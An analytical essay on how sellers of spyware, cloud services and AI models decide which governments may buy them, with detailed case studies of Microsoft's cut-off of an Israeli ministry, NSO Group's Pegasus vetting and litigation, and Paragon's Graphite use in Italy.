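# How private sellers choose who may buy dual-use AI and surveillance capabilities, and whether their choices can stand in for law

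## How choosing customers can work like law

In September 2025 Microsoft shut off cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense after finding evidence that supported parts of a press report about mass surveillance of Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft made the decision itself. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, its president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees that Microsoft is "not a government or a country" and that, like every company, it decides what to offer its customers.

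Customer selection is a seller's decision about which governments, firms or individuals may buy its products. Companies face this decision whenever they sell something that can protect people or hurt them, depending on who buys it. It matters most for spyware (software that secretly takes data from a phone or computer), knowledge of flaws in other companies' software, cloud computing and, more recently, advanced AI models. Export controls and sanctions cover some of these sales, but only the seller's own rules apply to much of the rest.

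### Dual-use capabilities, exploits and export licenses

A dual-use capability is a tool or service with both protective or lawful uses and seriously harmful ones. Police can use the same phone spyware to find a kidnapper or to read a journalist's messages. Export law starts from a narrower definition. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, a summary of the European Union's rules, defines dual-use items as those with both civil and military purposes. The US definition, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, distinguishes civil applications from those involving the military, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. Neither definition separates the two uses of spyware, since a civilian police force can carry out both. Lawmakers have partly addressed this. EU exporters need permission to sell cyber-surveillance items likely to serve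 internal repression or serious human rights violations, and the US regulations cover some purely civilian goods.

An exploit is code or a technique that uses a software flaw to break into a system, such as a message built to make the phone that receives it run hidden instructions. The flaw is a zero-day if the phone's maker does not yet know of it or has not yet fixed it. Definitions differ slightly. *Zero-day attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards body NIST, requires that the flaw was previously unknown, while Google counts flaws that attackers used before a public patch existed, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*.

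Private sellers are a large part of the zero-day business. Google's *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days in use in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. Google could say who was behind 42 of the 90. In 18 of those 42 cases, The Record reported, the definite or likely users were commercial surveillance vendors, which sell hacking tools to governments. Nobody has publicly accounted for the other 48, so the vendors' real share could be much higher or lower.

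An export license is a government's permission to supply a controlled item to a foreign buyer. A European firm that wants to sell phone-interception equipment to a ministry outside the EU has to tell its national authority who will use it, where and for what. Governments grant most such requests. The European Commission's *Komisjoni aruanne Euroopa Parlamendile ja nõukogule* (Estonian for "Commission report to the European Parliament and the Council") gives 293 authorizations and 13 denials for cyber-surveillance items in its latest figures, or about one refusal in every 24 decisions. In 2023 there were 330 authorizations and 20 denials. Exporters may not apply when they expect a refusal, so the ratio probably understates how many sales licensing prevents. Even with a license, the seller can still decide not to make the sale.

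### Three points of control

A seller can control a buyer before the sale, through the contract, and after delivery.

The first step is vetting, the checks a seller makes on a buyer before agreeing to sell. For example, a spyware company might find out whether judges supervise a police force's wiretaps before giving the force a demonstration. Refusing is simple at this stage because the seller has handed nothing over. But the seller has to predict how the buyer will behave, and a government that passes this year may behave quite differently after the next election. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* describes changes to the company's pre-contract review of national-security work.

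The contract then includes the seller's usage policy, which sets out what a buyer may do with the product. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and Microsoft (2025) confirmed that they bound the Israeli ministry like any other customer. Such a clause gives the seller grounds to act, but it does not physically prevent a breach and is of little use if the seller never learns of one.

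What happens after delivery therefore matters. Post-sale visibility is how much the seller can see of what the buyer does with the product. For instance, a cloud company can see that a customer's storage in one country has suddenly grown. Cut-off means suspending or ending the buyer's access, as when the cloud company closes that customer's account.

How much of this a seller can do depends on how it delivers the product. A hosted service runs on computers the seller controls, and the buyer reaches it over the internet, so the seller can choose whom to admit, set terms, watch at least some of the activity and switch the service off. When software is installed on the buyer's own machines, the seller can still vet the buyer and set terms, but after that it may be unable to see how the software is used or to switch it off. Microsoft acknowledged that it cannot see what customers do with its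 software on their own servers, and that its reviews of the Israeli ministry's conduct did not cover such use. A seller can regain some power to cut off a buyer by building in a license that expires or relying on the buyer's need for updates, but neither lets it see how the software is used.

A seller that hosts its product can monitor customers, but it won't necessarily do so. Microsoft promises customers not to open their files, so its investigators did not open the ministry's. Smith credited The Guardian's sources with information that Microsoft could not get because of this promise. The promise makes sense for nearly every customer, but it also protects customers who break the rules.

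Developers have the least control over who uses open-weight models, which are AI models whose files anyone can download and run. The French company Mistral AI released one, Mixtral 8x7B, over the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications and information policy, has pointed out that developers who publish a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) give up control over users and can't see what they do. Developers can't withdraw access either, because people who have the files can keep sharing them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that users can also retrain such a model to get past its built-in safeguards. The developer may attach license terms to the download, but it can't vet users or close their accounts.

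### When a seller's rule becomes de facto law

De facto law is a rule that determines in practice what people may do, though no legislature passed it. A seller's choice of customers comes close to this when few companies sell the capability, a refused buyer cannot easily get a similar one from another seller or a free source, and no statute governs who may buy.

These conditions must all hold at once. If dozens of companies sell the same thing, a refused buyer can easily go to another. If only two do, but a free version is nearly as good, a refusal is only a slightly greater obstacle. Free versions are common in AI. According to *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, more than half of the commercially available foundation models (general models on which others build products) were open-weight in 2025, and their average performance had improved rapidly since early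 2024. But average performance is weak evidence of whether an open model can replace the best closed one at a particular dangerous task, which is what matters to a refused buyer.

When a law already prohibits a sale, a seller that refuses the customer is carrying out that law, not setting its own policy. For example, the EU's Decision (CFSP) 2025/391 prohibits companies from providing crypto-asset wallets to Belarusian persons and residents, according to a later legal act on EUR-Lex.

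Most refusals to sell have no such effect. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) discusses a small clothing store whose supplier drops it for selling below the suggested price. The store loses a popular line and has to stock another, but the owner may still sell clothes. Even Microsoft's refusal is a doubtful case of de facto law because, according to press reports that Microsoft later cited, the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud.

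The conditions can also hold to different degrees, and one refusal can bind some buyers but not others. A provincial police force or a university laboratory probably can't build what a seller refuses to sell it, but a large intelligence service may be able to.

A decision to sell can work like law, just as a refusal can. When a company supplies spyware to police in a country whose parliament has never debated state hacking, the sale does much to determine what surveillance people there live under. Those people have no contract with the seller, and most will never hear of the sale.

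A company's rules about who may buy are law only in a de facto sense, because the company cannot jail anyone for ignoring its terms and a legislature can override them at any time. The rules can still work like law for people who need to know who may buy before a legislature has decided.

### How free a seller is to refuse

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) advises that a company may generally choose its business partners. It traces this rule to an early Supreme Court decision that protected a trader's "own independent discretion" about whom to deal with. The FTC says even a monopolist usually has this freedom, though with more exceptions.

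Competition law limits a seller's freedom to refuse customers. A refusal is illegal if it results from an anticompetitive agreement with other firms, or if it is part of a predatory or exclusionary plan to win or keep a monopoly. In a case from the 1950s, the only newspaper in a town dropped advertisers who also bought time on the local radio station, and the Supreme Court found that this strengthened the paper's dominance and threatened to eliminate the station as a competitor. A seller of dual-use capabilities that refuses a buyer on its own is on safe legal ground, but the buyer may go to another seller. If the few sellers agreed to refuse that buyer, they could close off the alternatives, but they might then have to persuade a court that their agreement was not anticompetitive.

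Once a contract is signed, a seller can stop supplying only if a term allows it or the buyer has breached the contract, which is one reason sellers put usage policies in contracts. Discrimination law in many countries forbids turning customers away for reasons such as race or religion. Under the export regulations reproduced in Chan Robles' *15 C.F.R. Part 730*, US companies may not take specified actions that support a foreign country's boycott of a state friendly to the United States. These antiboycott rules concern boycotts that a government fosters or imposes, so a company acting on its own findings about a buyer's conduct is in a different position, but it would be wise to record its reasons. Sanctions law removes the choice for the buyers and services it covers. In some regulated industries, such as local telephone service, companies may have to deal with others on non-discriminatory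 terms.

Hardly any of this bears on whether a buyer will misuse the product. Courts consider harm to competition in competition cases and the parties' promises to each other in contract cases, and a person whose phone the buyer hacks is not a party to either kind of case.

### The UN Guiding Principles

That person does appear in the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, the closest thing to an international standard for these decisions. John Ruggie drew up the 31 principles as the UN Secretary-General's special representative, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in June 2011. Under them, states must protect people against abuse by companies. Companies have their own responsibility to respect human rights, whether or not the state meets its duty. People who suffer abuse should have access to a remedy.

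For a company choosing its customers, the most useful parts concern due diligence and leverage. Due diligence means finding out whom the business might harm, acting on the findings, checking whether that worked and telling outsiders about it. It should begin as early as possible, because contract terms can raise or lower the risk, and continue for as long as the business does. Leverage is the ability to change the conduct of whoever is doing the harm. A company should use any leverage it has over an abusive customer (Principle 19) and, if it has none, look for ways to gain some, for instance by working with others. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, taking into account whether leaving would itself hurt people, so a seller can find reasons here to stay as well as to leave.

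A seller's responsibility depends on how closely it is involved in the abuse. A company that has contributed to an abuse should help to put it right. If its product is only "directly linked" to the abuse through a customer, it should still try to prevent or reduce the harm, but it need not provide the remedy. Which of these applies to a spyware maker whose client hacks a dissident is unclear. Principle 22 applies where companies "identify" that they have caused or contributed to harm, so the company that would have to provide the remedy is the first to judge whether it is responsible.

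The Guiding Principles do not bind companies as law. Human rights treaties generally place their obligations on states, and the Principles are not a treaty, so states cannot ratify them. Their opening pages also disclaim any intention of "creating new international law obligations". The UN's human rights office nevertheless rejects the word "voluntary" for them. It explains in *Frequently Asked Questions about the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2014) that national legislation can make parts of them compulsory, and that companies can write them into contracts that courts will usually enforce.

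The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive is legislation of this kind. White & Case's *Simplified, not abandoned* explains that it requires companies to identify and address harm to human rights. In February 2026, however, the EU narrowed it to companies with more than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in turnover, according to The National Law Review's *Corporate Reporting and Due Diligence Entering a New Era in the EU* (2026). A spyware company or exploit broker with a few hundred staff falls far below these thresholds.

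### Six questions for any seller

People generally know who passed a statute, where to read it and which court to go to. A company's rule may do as well on these points or much worse. Principle 31 of the Guiding Principles lists what makes a complaints procedure effective, including that it be predictable, equitable and transparent. The list is about complaints rather than sales, but the same concerns apply to the rule that decides who may buy. Six questions address these concerns, and they apply equally to a spyware company, to AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and to a government that draws up its own list of approved buyers.

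1. Who writes the rule? It could be a board, a sales department, or an official whose informal request the company finds it wise to follow.
2. Does the seller publish it? Buyers cannot plan around criteria they have never seen. A company may also publish its criteria while keeping its decisions secret, and then outsiders cannot tell whether it follows them.
3. Does the seller treat like buyers alike? Two ministries with the same record ought to get the same answer, even if one of them is a far bigger account.
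4. Can the seller see the use? If not, the limits in the contract rest on the buyer's word, or on a journalist finding out.
5. What is the penalty? It can run from a warning to the end of all business. Microsoft disabled particular subscriptions and continued to supply the Israeli ministry with other services.
6. Who can appeal? A refused buyer may want a hearing, and so may the people whom an accepted buyer has harmed. Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had been within the terms. The Guiding Principles are more concerned with the people harmed, for whom Principle 29 recommends a complaints channel at the company itself.

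## NSO Group: a vetting policy and its record

NSO Group, an Israeli company founded in 2010, sells governments Pegasus, spyware that copies data from a target's smartphone. NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2021* (2021) describes how the company decides which governments may buy, and its *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023) describes a revised version of the procedure. NSO calls itself the first company in its industry to commit publicly to the UN Guiding Principles. Researchers, journalists and a US court have since produced a good deal of evidence that can be compared with the written policy.

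### How NSO decides who may buy

NSO starts by ruling some countries out. In 2021 it had a list of more than 55 countries it would not sell to, for reasons including human rights, corruption and regulatory restrictions. By the end of 2023 the list had 58. NSO does not name the countries in either report.

For any other country, compliance staff calculate a score from 1 to 100, using nine outside indices of such things as press freedom, corruption and the rule of law. They then put the proposed sale in a category from A to D, with D the riskiest, depending on which product the agency wants, what the agency does and how long the license would last. The score and the category together give a risk level. NSO used this chart in 2023:

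| Country score | Category A | Category B | Category C | Category D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 60 | Low | Low | Moderate | No sale |
| 46–60 | Low | Moderate | Elevated | No sale |
| 26–45 | Moderate | Moderate | Elevated | No sale |
| Below 25 | No sale | No sale | No sale | No sale |

The minimum score had been 20 until NSO raised it in 2021.

The risk level determines how much checking follows. Staff search the press in English and local languages, check sanctions lists and study the country's surveillance law. For riskier sales they also hire outside investigators. NSO's general counsel then sets the final risk level. A management committee of three executives, including the chief executive and the general counsel, decides whether to go ahead with the sale.

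The chief executive and the general counsel also sit on a second committee, which can veto the riskiest sales. In 2021 NSO described the committee's chairman as an independent adviser, though he was also a senior adviser to Novalpina Capital, the investment firm that backed NSO. Yuval Karniel, the committee's independent director in 2023, had been one of NSO's outside advisers two years earlier. NSO staff could therefore appeal to people above the sales department, but all of them had ties to the company.

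The buyer signs a contract promising to use Pegasus only against terrorism and serious crime, to get written approval from an independent authority, and not to target people for their political opinions or for lawfully defending human rights. NSO supplies its own definitions of the crimes, which prevail under the contract if they conflict materially with the country's law. For instance, its definition of a national security threat excludes embarrassment of the government. On paper, NSO can therefore forbid a police force from using Pegasus in ways that the country's law allows.

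### How NSO enforces the contract

Enforcement usually begins with a complaint from outside the company. People who think a customer has targeted them can write to an email address that a compliance officer monitors, and NSO also follows press reports and the findings of campaign groups. Staff first check whether the allegation is technically possible, including whether the agency is a customer and had a working system at the time. If it is possible, the management committee can appoint a lawyer-led team to question the customer and ask for its records. Pegasus logs what each operator does, including which phones they target, and the customer cannot alter the log. NSO needs the customer's permission to read it, but can suspend a customer that refuses to cooperate.

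The penalties range from retraining to what NSO calls a kill switch, which shuts down the customer's system and removes its access to every phone it is monitoring. NSO therefore can't claim that it has no way to stop a customer. It also has an automatic check that uninstalls Pegasus from any phone on a "blocklist", though it does not disclose whose phones are on the list. Another automatic check is meant to protect certain government officials and military personnel.

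NSO says it cannot see whom its customers target unless they open the log for an investigation. It therefore depends on complaints to learn of misuse, and a victim may find it hard to make one that NSO will accept. Traces on a phone can show that someone used Pegasus without showing which agency it was, and NSO keeps its customer list secret. In 2020, NSO did not pursue seven of the 12 reports it received, either because it could not find enough information or because the report clearly had nothing to do with its system. In a letter published by Amnesty International (2021), rights groups complained that NSO had given few details of how it investigates or what it considers a "well-founded report" of misuse.

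NSO has the complaints channel that the Guiding Principles recommend, but even a victim whose complaint succeeds may never learn the result. NSO says its customers' confidentiality terms prevent it from telling victims what it found or did, or even whether the agency is a customer.

### The numbers

By its own figures, NSO did turn business away.

| | 2021 report | 2023 report |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 60 in 40 countries | 56 in 31 countries |
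| New sales refused over human rights | About 15% (Pegasus, May 2020 to April 2021) | About 10% (since 2021) |
| Reports of misuse | 12 (in 2020) | 39 (since January 2021) |
| Investigations | 5 (in 2020) | 19 (since 2021) |
| Customers suspended or ended after investigation | 1 (in 2020) | 6 |

The refusals apparently included larger deals. NSO Group valued the new business it had rejected at more than $80 million a year, about 35% of the value of all applications. In 2021 it also said it had disconnected five customers for misuse since 2016 and dropped five more over human rights concerns, at a loss of over $100 million in revenue. It put the loss from the six later cases at $57 million.

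Some of NSO's figures are inconsistent. In its 2021 report, NSO said in one passage that it had conducted 12 misuse investigations in the past year, and in another that it had received 12 reports and investigated five. In 2023 it credited its compliance work with a significant reduction in reports of misuse, but 39 reports in three years is an average of 13 a year, slightly more than in 2020. Reports may well have fallen after a high number in 2021, but NSO did not give yearly totals.

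NSO also wrote in 2021 that allegations of misuse amounted to less than 0.5% of customers' uses of Pegasus over three years. This is weak evidence of good behavior, because spyware works in secret and most targets don't know they have anything to complain about. In *NSO Group's new transparency report is "another missed opportunity"*, Danna Ingleton of Amnesty International's technology program said the report read like a sales brochure. Amnesty also criticized NSO for ignoring remedies for victims and leaving out some of the lawsuits against it.

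NSO has since disclosed less. Its transparency report of January 7, 2026, omitted how many customers it had, how many it had refused and how many it had dropped over abuses, according to The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking*. NSO did advertise its participation in the Pall Mall Process, a diplomatic effort on commercial hacking tools, but the French and British organizers said they had not invited it. Without the figures, outsiders can no longer tell, even from NSO's own account, whether it enforces its policy.

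### The Israeli export license

Israel's Defense Ministry must also approve NSO's sales, because Pegasus counts as a defense article under export law. NSO needs a marketing license from the ministry before it may discuss a sale, and an export license before it may complete one. The buying government must also sign a declaration to the ministry. NSO then configures each customer's system to match the limits in both the license and the contract.

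NSO can therefore choose only among buyers that Israel will accept. When the ministry refuses a license, that is ordinary export control. NSO's own policy matters only when it declines a sale that Israel would allow. NSO has not published how many of its refusals were of this kind.

NSO Group wrote in 2021 that the ministry had refused licenses "in quite a few cases". NSO says this review comes after its own, so the ministry probably stopped at least some sales that NSO had been ready to make. That suggests the state was sometimes stricter than NSO, though its reasons may have had little to do with human rights.

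Israel's approval does not guarantee a careful buyer. Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital rights group Access Now, disputed NSO's argument that strict licensing makes it a responsible seller. She told The Record that Israel had approved sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Azerbaijan, Serbia and Rwanda. NSO is also responsible for these sales, because a license does not require it to sell.

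Diplomatic considerations affected who could keep Pegasus, though how much is hard to establish. NSO Group's due diligence includes "strategic input" from interested governments, and the company acknowledged dropping some customers that held valid licenses after it identified new "political, legal, diplomatic, or human rights risks". NSO doesn't say how often diplomacy affected these decisions, or whether it ever helped a doubtful buyer get approved. Israel has at least treated the company's fortunes as its own concern. *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) cites Haaretz reporting that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's office approached officials in Washington on NSO's behalf.

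### Whom the customers targeted

NSO's customers have repeatedly used Pegasus against people whom the contract is supposed to protect. Pegasus infected the phone of the Thai activist Jatupat Boonpattararaksa three times in 2021, according to Amnesty International's *Ruling against NSO Group in Whatsapp case a "momentous win"* (2025). Amnesty's Security Lab, which examines phones for spyware, was also the technical partner in the Pegasus Project, a joint investigation of the spyware's use, in 2021. John Scott-Railton of The Citizen Lab, which also does forensic work on phones, has spent years researching the use of Pegasus against scores of devices belonging to civil society.

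In February 2025 Amnesty found that someone had used Pegasus to target two journalists in Serbia. The Record reported that this was the third time in two years that Amnesty had documented Pegasus attacks on Serbian civil society. Three findings in one country are hard to reconcile with NSO's promise of immediate action. But NSO won't name its customers, so it is unclear whether a single agency was responsible or whether NSO did anything between the findings.

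Democracies have bought Pegasus too. Panagiotopoulos lists Poland and Spain among the states that have deployed it, and reports that users of NSO's technology have targeted US officials. A country score measures a country's institutions in general, so it may be a poor guide to how one intelligence agency will use Pegasus.

NSO says that it investigates reports of misuse and has cut customers off. In a reply to one set of allegations, it said that its products "are not tools to surveil dissidents", and in another reply it said that customers must agree to its conditions before they may use Pegasus. It also disputes particular findings. Citizen Lab's *Spyware Litigation Tracker* lists its correspondence with the company, including NSO's December 2020 letter responding to a report called *The Great iPwn* and Citizen Lab's answer the next month. In 2023 NSO dismissed many of the reports it had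 received since 2021 as baseless.

NSO's best argument is that the public hears only about the abuses, because police and intelligence agencies keep their successes secret. The company quotes an unnamed Western European client that credited Pegasus with the rescue of hostages in 2023. That may be true, and a government might reasonably want spyware for that kind of use, but it doesn't show who else has Pegasus. NSO has access to evidence that could settle some disputes over who hacked whom, but it has promised its customers not to publish that evidence.

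### WhatsApp v. NSO

A US court case uncovered some of what NSO had kept secret. WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Meta, sued NSO over the use of Pegasus against 1,400 of its users in 2019. NSO had consistently described itself as only a supplier. It wrote in its *Human Rights Policy* (2019), "We never use or participate in the use of our products," and as late as December 2023 it still said that it did not operate Pegasus.

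Documents from the lawsuit contradict this. According to Amnesty International, they revealed that NSO, not its government customers, "installs and extracts" the data from a target's phone. Panagiotopoulos likewise concludes that the documents suggest NSO itself operated the system. Both accounts could be partly true if the customer picks the phone number and NSO's system does the rest. NSO could then truthfully say that it doesn't choose the targets, but it could hardly say that it takes no part in the surveillance.

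NSO's role in installing the spyware affects whether it owes victims a remedy under the Guiding Principles, because a seller that installs the spyware looks much more like a contributor to the abuse than one whose product is merely linked to it. NSO could describe that role in its own words in its transparency reports, and readers could not demand the underlying documents. Its opponent in the lawsuit had the money and the legal means to press for them.

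In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $167 million in punitive damages against NSO. Judge Phyllis Hamilton later ruled this excessive, cut it to $4 million, and permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users (Kovacs, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*, October 2025). If NSO's own figures are right, it has lost far more than $4 million by ending contracts, so the injunction was probably the more serious penalty.

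Enforcing the court's order has been difficult. On June 8, 2026, Meta announced that it was asking the court to hold NSO in contempt over new attempts to trick WhatsApp users into clicking malicious links, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026). The evidence came from one Meta security engineer, Andrew Blaich, who found 23 new WhatsApp accounts that resembled earlier NSO test accounts in how they were registered, the devices involved and their connections to servers that Meta attributes to NSO.

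Hamilton denied the request on October 16. She held that WhatsApp had not supplied "clear and convincing evidence" and had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting the detail it gave, according to Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*. She found only that WhatsApp had failed to prove a violation, not that NSO had obeyed the injunction. WhatsApp had feared that explaining how it detects NSO would teach spyware companies to avoid detection. Apple dropped its own suit against NSO in September 2024 for a similar reason. If companies must expose their defenses to prove a violation, some will probably decide that suing is not worth it.

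People hacked by NSO's customers have had less success in court than the company whose service carried the attack. Journalists and other staff of El Faro, a Central American news organization, also sued NSO in California. The trial court dismissed their case, an appeals court revived it, and the trial court dismissed it again on September 30, 2026. They intend to appeal, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*.

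### The US blacklist and the campaign to return

In November 2021, before the verdict, the US Commerce Department put NSO on the Entity List, a register of foreign organizations to which American companies may not supply controlled goods without a license. Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) explained that such licenses are refused by default. The stated reason was that NSO had supplied spyware to foreign governments that used it maliciously against journalists, activists and others, so NSO's own vetting had evidently not satisfied the department.

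The list does not stop anyone from buying Pegasus. An executive order that President Biden signed in March 2023 separately restricts the US government's own use of commercial spyware.

NSO has spent heavily to get off the list. Panagiotopoulos counts at least $7.6 million in lobbying fees from 2020 to 2024. In November 2023, a month after the Hamas attack on Israel, NSO's lawyers wrote to request an urgent meeting with Secretary of State Antony Blinken. The letter appears in The Intercept's *NSO Lobbyists' "Urgent" Request for Meeting With Antony Blinken* (2023). The Biden administration kept NSO on the list.

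NSO has since changed its leadership and has been moving into American ownership, with new investors led by the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds. In November 2025 NSO announced that David Friedman, President Trump's former ambassador to Israel, would become its chairman. Friedman has pledged to recruit American law enforcement agencies as customers. The chief executive, Yaron Shohat, stepped down in early 2026. Omri Lavie, the former majority owner, who had sat on the committee that could veto sales, has also left.

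Friedman presents this as a new phase with stronger governance, and says that preventing abuse depends on finding trustworthy clients. People who appear to be close to NSO call the blacklisting entirely political and complain that Biden officials never explained it. NSO's critics reply that researchers and journalists had documented hundreds of abuses. New ownership alone is weak evidence that the company has changed, because it has changed hands before. Amnesty International, Privacy International and SOMO's *Operating from the Shadows* (2021) traces NSO's years under another investment firm, Francisco Partners, from 2014 to 2019, and a further change of ownership in 2019. Proof that NSO now chooses its clients better would be more persuasive, but in January 2026 the company stopped publishing the numbers that might have helped show this.

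An interagency committee that includes the Commerce, State and Defense departments reviews requests for removal from the list. Panagiotopoulos suggests that NSO may also try to avoid the listing by becoming an American company, since the list covers only foreign ones. In June 2026 The Straits Times still described NSO as blacklisted. The Trump White House reportedly has no plans to rescind Biden's order, so federal agencies could still be restricted in using Pegasus even if NSO got off the list.

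## Paragon: selling spyware only to democracies

Paragon Solutions, an Israeli competitor of NSO, chooses its customers mainly by how their countries are governed. Its founders in 2019 included Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, and Ehud Schneorson, a former commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200. Its spyware, Graphite, reportedly gives access to a phone's messaging apps rather than control over the whole device. According to Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025), a senior executive told Forbes in 2021 that "authoritarian or non-democratic regimes would never be customers".

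### Who may buy Graphite

NSO rules out a list of countries and then scores each proposed sale to the others. Paragon instead specifies what kind of state may buy. In February 2025 its executive chairman, John Fleming, described its customers as "a select group of global democracies", mostly the US and its allies, according to TechRadar's *Israeli spyware company confirms US government and friends are customers*. Calcalist noted that NSO has reportedly sold to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which a democracies-only rule would exclude.

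Fleming did not list the eligible countries or explain what counts as a democracy. Paragon later gave a somewhat fuller description to COPASIR, Italy's parliamentary committee on the intelligence services. *Relazione sull'utilizzo dello spyware «Graphite» da parte dei servizi di informazione* (COPASIR, 2025) records that Paragon sells only to public bodies in states that can guarantee human rights and civil liberties, and that it considers controls on the customer, the law and technical safeguards. Paragon therefore does some review, but the committee gave no thresholds or list of countries.

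Citizen Lab traced servers that it suspects belong to Paragon customers in Australia, Canada, Cyprus, Denmark, Israel and Singapore. The evidence is circumstantial, and Fleming replied that the summary he had seen contained inaccuracies but did not specify them. Singapore is the one doubtful democracy on the list, because it holds elections but the same party has governed since 1959. If Singapore is a customer, Paragon either defines democracy broadly or gives more weight to good relations with Washington than to democracy.

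Paragon also restricts how customers may use its spyware. Fleming said that the company's terms prohibit "the illicit targeting of journalists and other civil society figures", and that it would end its relationship with any customer that broke them. According to COPASIR, the Italian contract banned use against journalists and human rights activists, and also banned harming people merely for their religion, ethnicity or political opinions, among other grounds.

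### The Italian case

Both of Italy's intelligence agencies had Graphite. The foreign agency, AISE, signed its contract in December 2023 and began using the system the next month. The domestic agency, AISI, had started working with Paragon in 2023.

Paragon's spyware, Graphite, could enter a phone through WhatsApp without the owner touching anything. The attacker added the target to a WhatsApp group and sent a PDF file. The phone automatically generated a preview of the file, and doing so ran hidden code that installed the spyware. WhatsApp noticed suspicious activity in October 2024, identified the flaw on December 11 and fixed it on December 17. On January 31, 2025, it warned the holders of about 90 accounts that it believed Graphite had targeted them. Seven of the accounts had Italian numbers.

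Three of the Italians let Citizen Lab examine their phones. Francesco Cancellato edits Fanpage, a news site that has investigated extremists connected to Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's party. Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia founded Mediterranea Saving Humans, which rescues migrants at sea. In March 2025 Citizen Lab reported traces of Graphite on Casarini's and Caccia's phones. The traces on Caccia's phone came from seven dates, the last of which was the day of WhatsApp's warning. Citizen Lab found none on Cancellato's phone but cautioned that Android logs are patchy, so an infection could leave no trace.

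In June, Citizen Lab confirmed infections on the iPhones of two more journalists, Cancellato's colleague Ciro Pellegrino and a European reporter who stayed anonymous. Citizen Lab linked both to the same Paragon customer, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Journalists Targeted by Paragon Spyware, Citizen Lab Confirms*.

The Italian government changed its account several times. On February 6 it denied knowledge of the affair. The same night, The Guardian reported that Paragon had cancelled its contracts with two Italian customers after getting unsatisfactory answers. On February 12 a minister, Luca Ciriani, told parliament that the government had a contract and that it was still running. Two days later Paragon and the agencies agreed to suspend Graphite, though according to COPASIR the suspension applied only to new targets.

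COPASIR confirmed on June 5 that the government had authorized the use of Graphite in an operation that covered Casarini and Caccia. The committee considered the surveillance lawful and reported that the agencies had kept to Paragon's contract, because they had targeted the two men over possible links to irregular immigration and not as human rights activists. On that reading, a customer can get around the ban on targeting activists by giving another reason for targeting them.

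The committee's dates are also hard to reconcile. It wrote that the operation ended in May 2024 but that the government authorized Graphite for it in September 2024. Citizen Lab found the spyware still running in January 2025.

The committee concluded that the agencies had not used Graphite on Cancellato. On May 7, its members had searched the system's database and audit log for his number at both agencies and found nothing. They had also found no request for authorization. Osservatorio Nessuno's *Italy's intelligence oversight committee COPASIR report on Graphite spyware raises more questions* (2025) questioned whether the committee had just trusted what a graphical interface showed it. The committee also noted that Paragon did not stop its other customers from targeting Italian numbers, so a foreign government might have been responsible.

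### Who ended the contracts

Within days of the committee's report, Paragon told the Israeli newspaper Haaretz that it had offered Italy's government and parliament a way to determine whether anyone had used its system against Cancellato. The Italians declined, and Paragon said it had therefore ended its contracts. In a further statement, quoted in LaPresse's *Spyware case Paragon for questions about journalist surveillance ask Italy* (2025), Paragon attributed the break to "suspected misuse that exceeded the usage conditions". It did not say it knew who had hacked the editor.

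Italian intelligence sources admitted refusing the check. They called it "invasive, unverifiable in its scope, results and method", and said that letting a private foreign company read the logs would have exposed secrets and damaged the agencies' standing with their allies. But they denied that Paragon had dropped the agencies as customers. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Paragon, contract with Italy terminated over cancelled case* reports their claim that the two sides signed a document on April 12, 2025, ending the relationship without further demands.

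The accounts may be partly compatible, since Paragon could have insisted on leaving and then signed an agreed exit. If the April date is right, the contracts formally ended ten weeks after WhatsApp's warning, which is slow for a company with a "zero-tolerance policy". Paragon enforced its terms at some cost to itself if it cut off a democracy for breaking them, but it may only have been limiting the damage if it agreed to part after a public scandal.

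In March 2026 prosecutors in Rome and Naples confirmed that Cancellato had been hacked, Kirchgaessner and Giuffrida (2026) reported in *Italy*. The attack came at the same time as those on the two activists, on December 14, 2024, three days before WhatsApp fixed the flaw, and the prosecutors suspected a single "infection campaign". Because Italy had authorized the use of Graphite against the activists, the shared timing makes an unrelated foreign customer less likely. It does not prove who attacked Cancellato, and Blueprint for Free Speech's *Italian hacking scandal exposes the myth of 'ethical spyware'* notes that the investigators had no evidence tying the domestic agency to the attack.

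Paragon said in 2025 that it was willing to help investigators. But by June 2026 it had not answered the requests Italian prosecutors sent through Israel, according to Violante's *Spyware Graphite, Paragon non risponde alla magistratura italiana* (2026). The investigation was still open in November 2026, when the sea rescue group Sea-Watch asked prosecutors to add its own complaint. That complaint concerns a 2021 infection that experts have not linked to any particular spyware, according to Il Post's *L'ong Sea-Watch dice che la sua portavoce in Italia è stata spiata* (2026).

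### What Paragon could see

Graphite keeps two records, both on the customer's premises. A database holds the material taken from each target's phone, and the customer can delete entries from it. An audit log records every operation and login, including Paragon's maintenance visits, and the customer cannot erase it. Paragon's representatives told COPASIR that the company has no access to the targets' identities or their data.

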